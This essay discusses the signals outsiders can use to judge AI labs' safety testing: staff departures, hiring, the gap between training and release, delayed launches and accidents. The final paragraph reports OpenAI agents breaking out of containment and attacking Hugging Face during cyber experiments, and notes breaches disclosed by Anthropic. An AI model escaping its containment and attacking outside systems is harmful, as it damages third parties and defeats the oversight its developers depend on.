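Nearly half of OpenAI's researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence reportedly left in 2024, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on such work were "being increasingly marginalized", though he said he could not see what was going on behind the scenes. OpenAI still kept testing its models and publishing the results. The best-known departures came from a team that researched how to control much more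 advanced AI, while a separate preparedness team ran the tests on GPT-4o.

Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after September 2025. Those departures are more relevant because the team was small and had worked on xAI's model cards. But xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 that November, so either someone was still running tests or the staff who left had already finished them. The loss of experienced staff is better evidence of worse testing afterwards than of no testing.

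Job titles are a poor guide to a lab's safety work. Fortune (2026) described Jimmy Ba as having led "research and safety efforts" at xAI. If Kim's account is accurate, the company had put an opponent of safety work in charge of it. Hiring someone with a record in the field is a little more informative. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, which suggests that it intended to keep testing but is not evidence about the models it had already released.

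The time between the end of training and release would be a very useful sign of how much testing a lab could have done, if outsiders knew it. A gap of one week would rule out an uplift trial on the final version, though the lab may have done longer tests on earlier checkpoints. Labs seldom publish the date training ended, and further training after the main run makes it debatable which date counts as the end. Without that date, an observer may mistake the time between two product launches for the time available for testing.

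A delayed release can reveal more about a lab's testing than a quick one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed Astra in August 2026 because it feared hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. The company could hardly have judged this without testing Astra's hacking ability. A lab might exaggerate a danger to make its product sound impressive, but postponing a launch costs money, so a delay is more credible than a claim alone.

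Accidents are the strongest of these signs, since no lab would cause one on purpose to appear careful. When OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, the public learned that the company had been running demanding cyber experiments on unreleased models and had contained them badly. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July and then said it had paused cybersecurity tests of its models, an unusual disclosure that also showed it had been running them. The dates of the cyber tests therefore matter when reading the card for an Anthropic model from that period.
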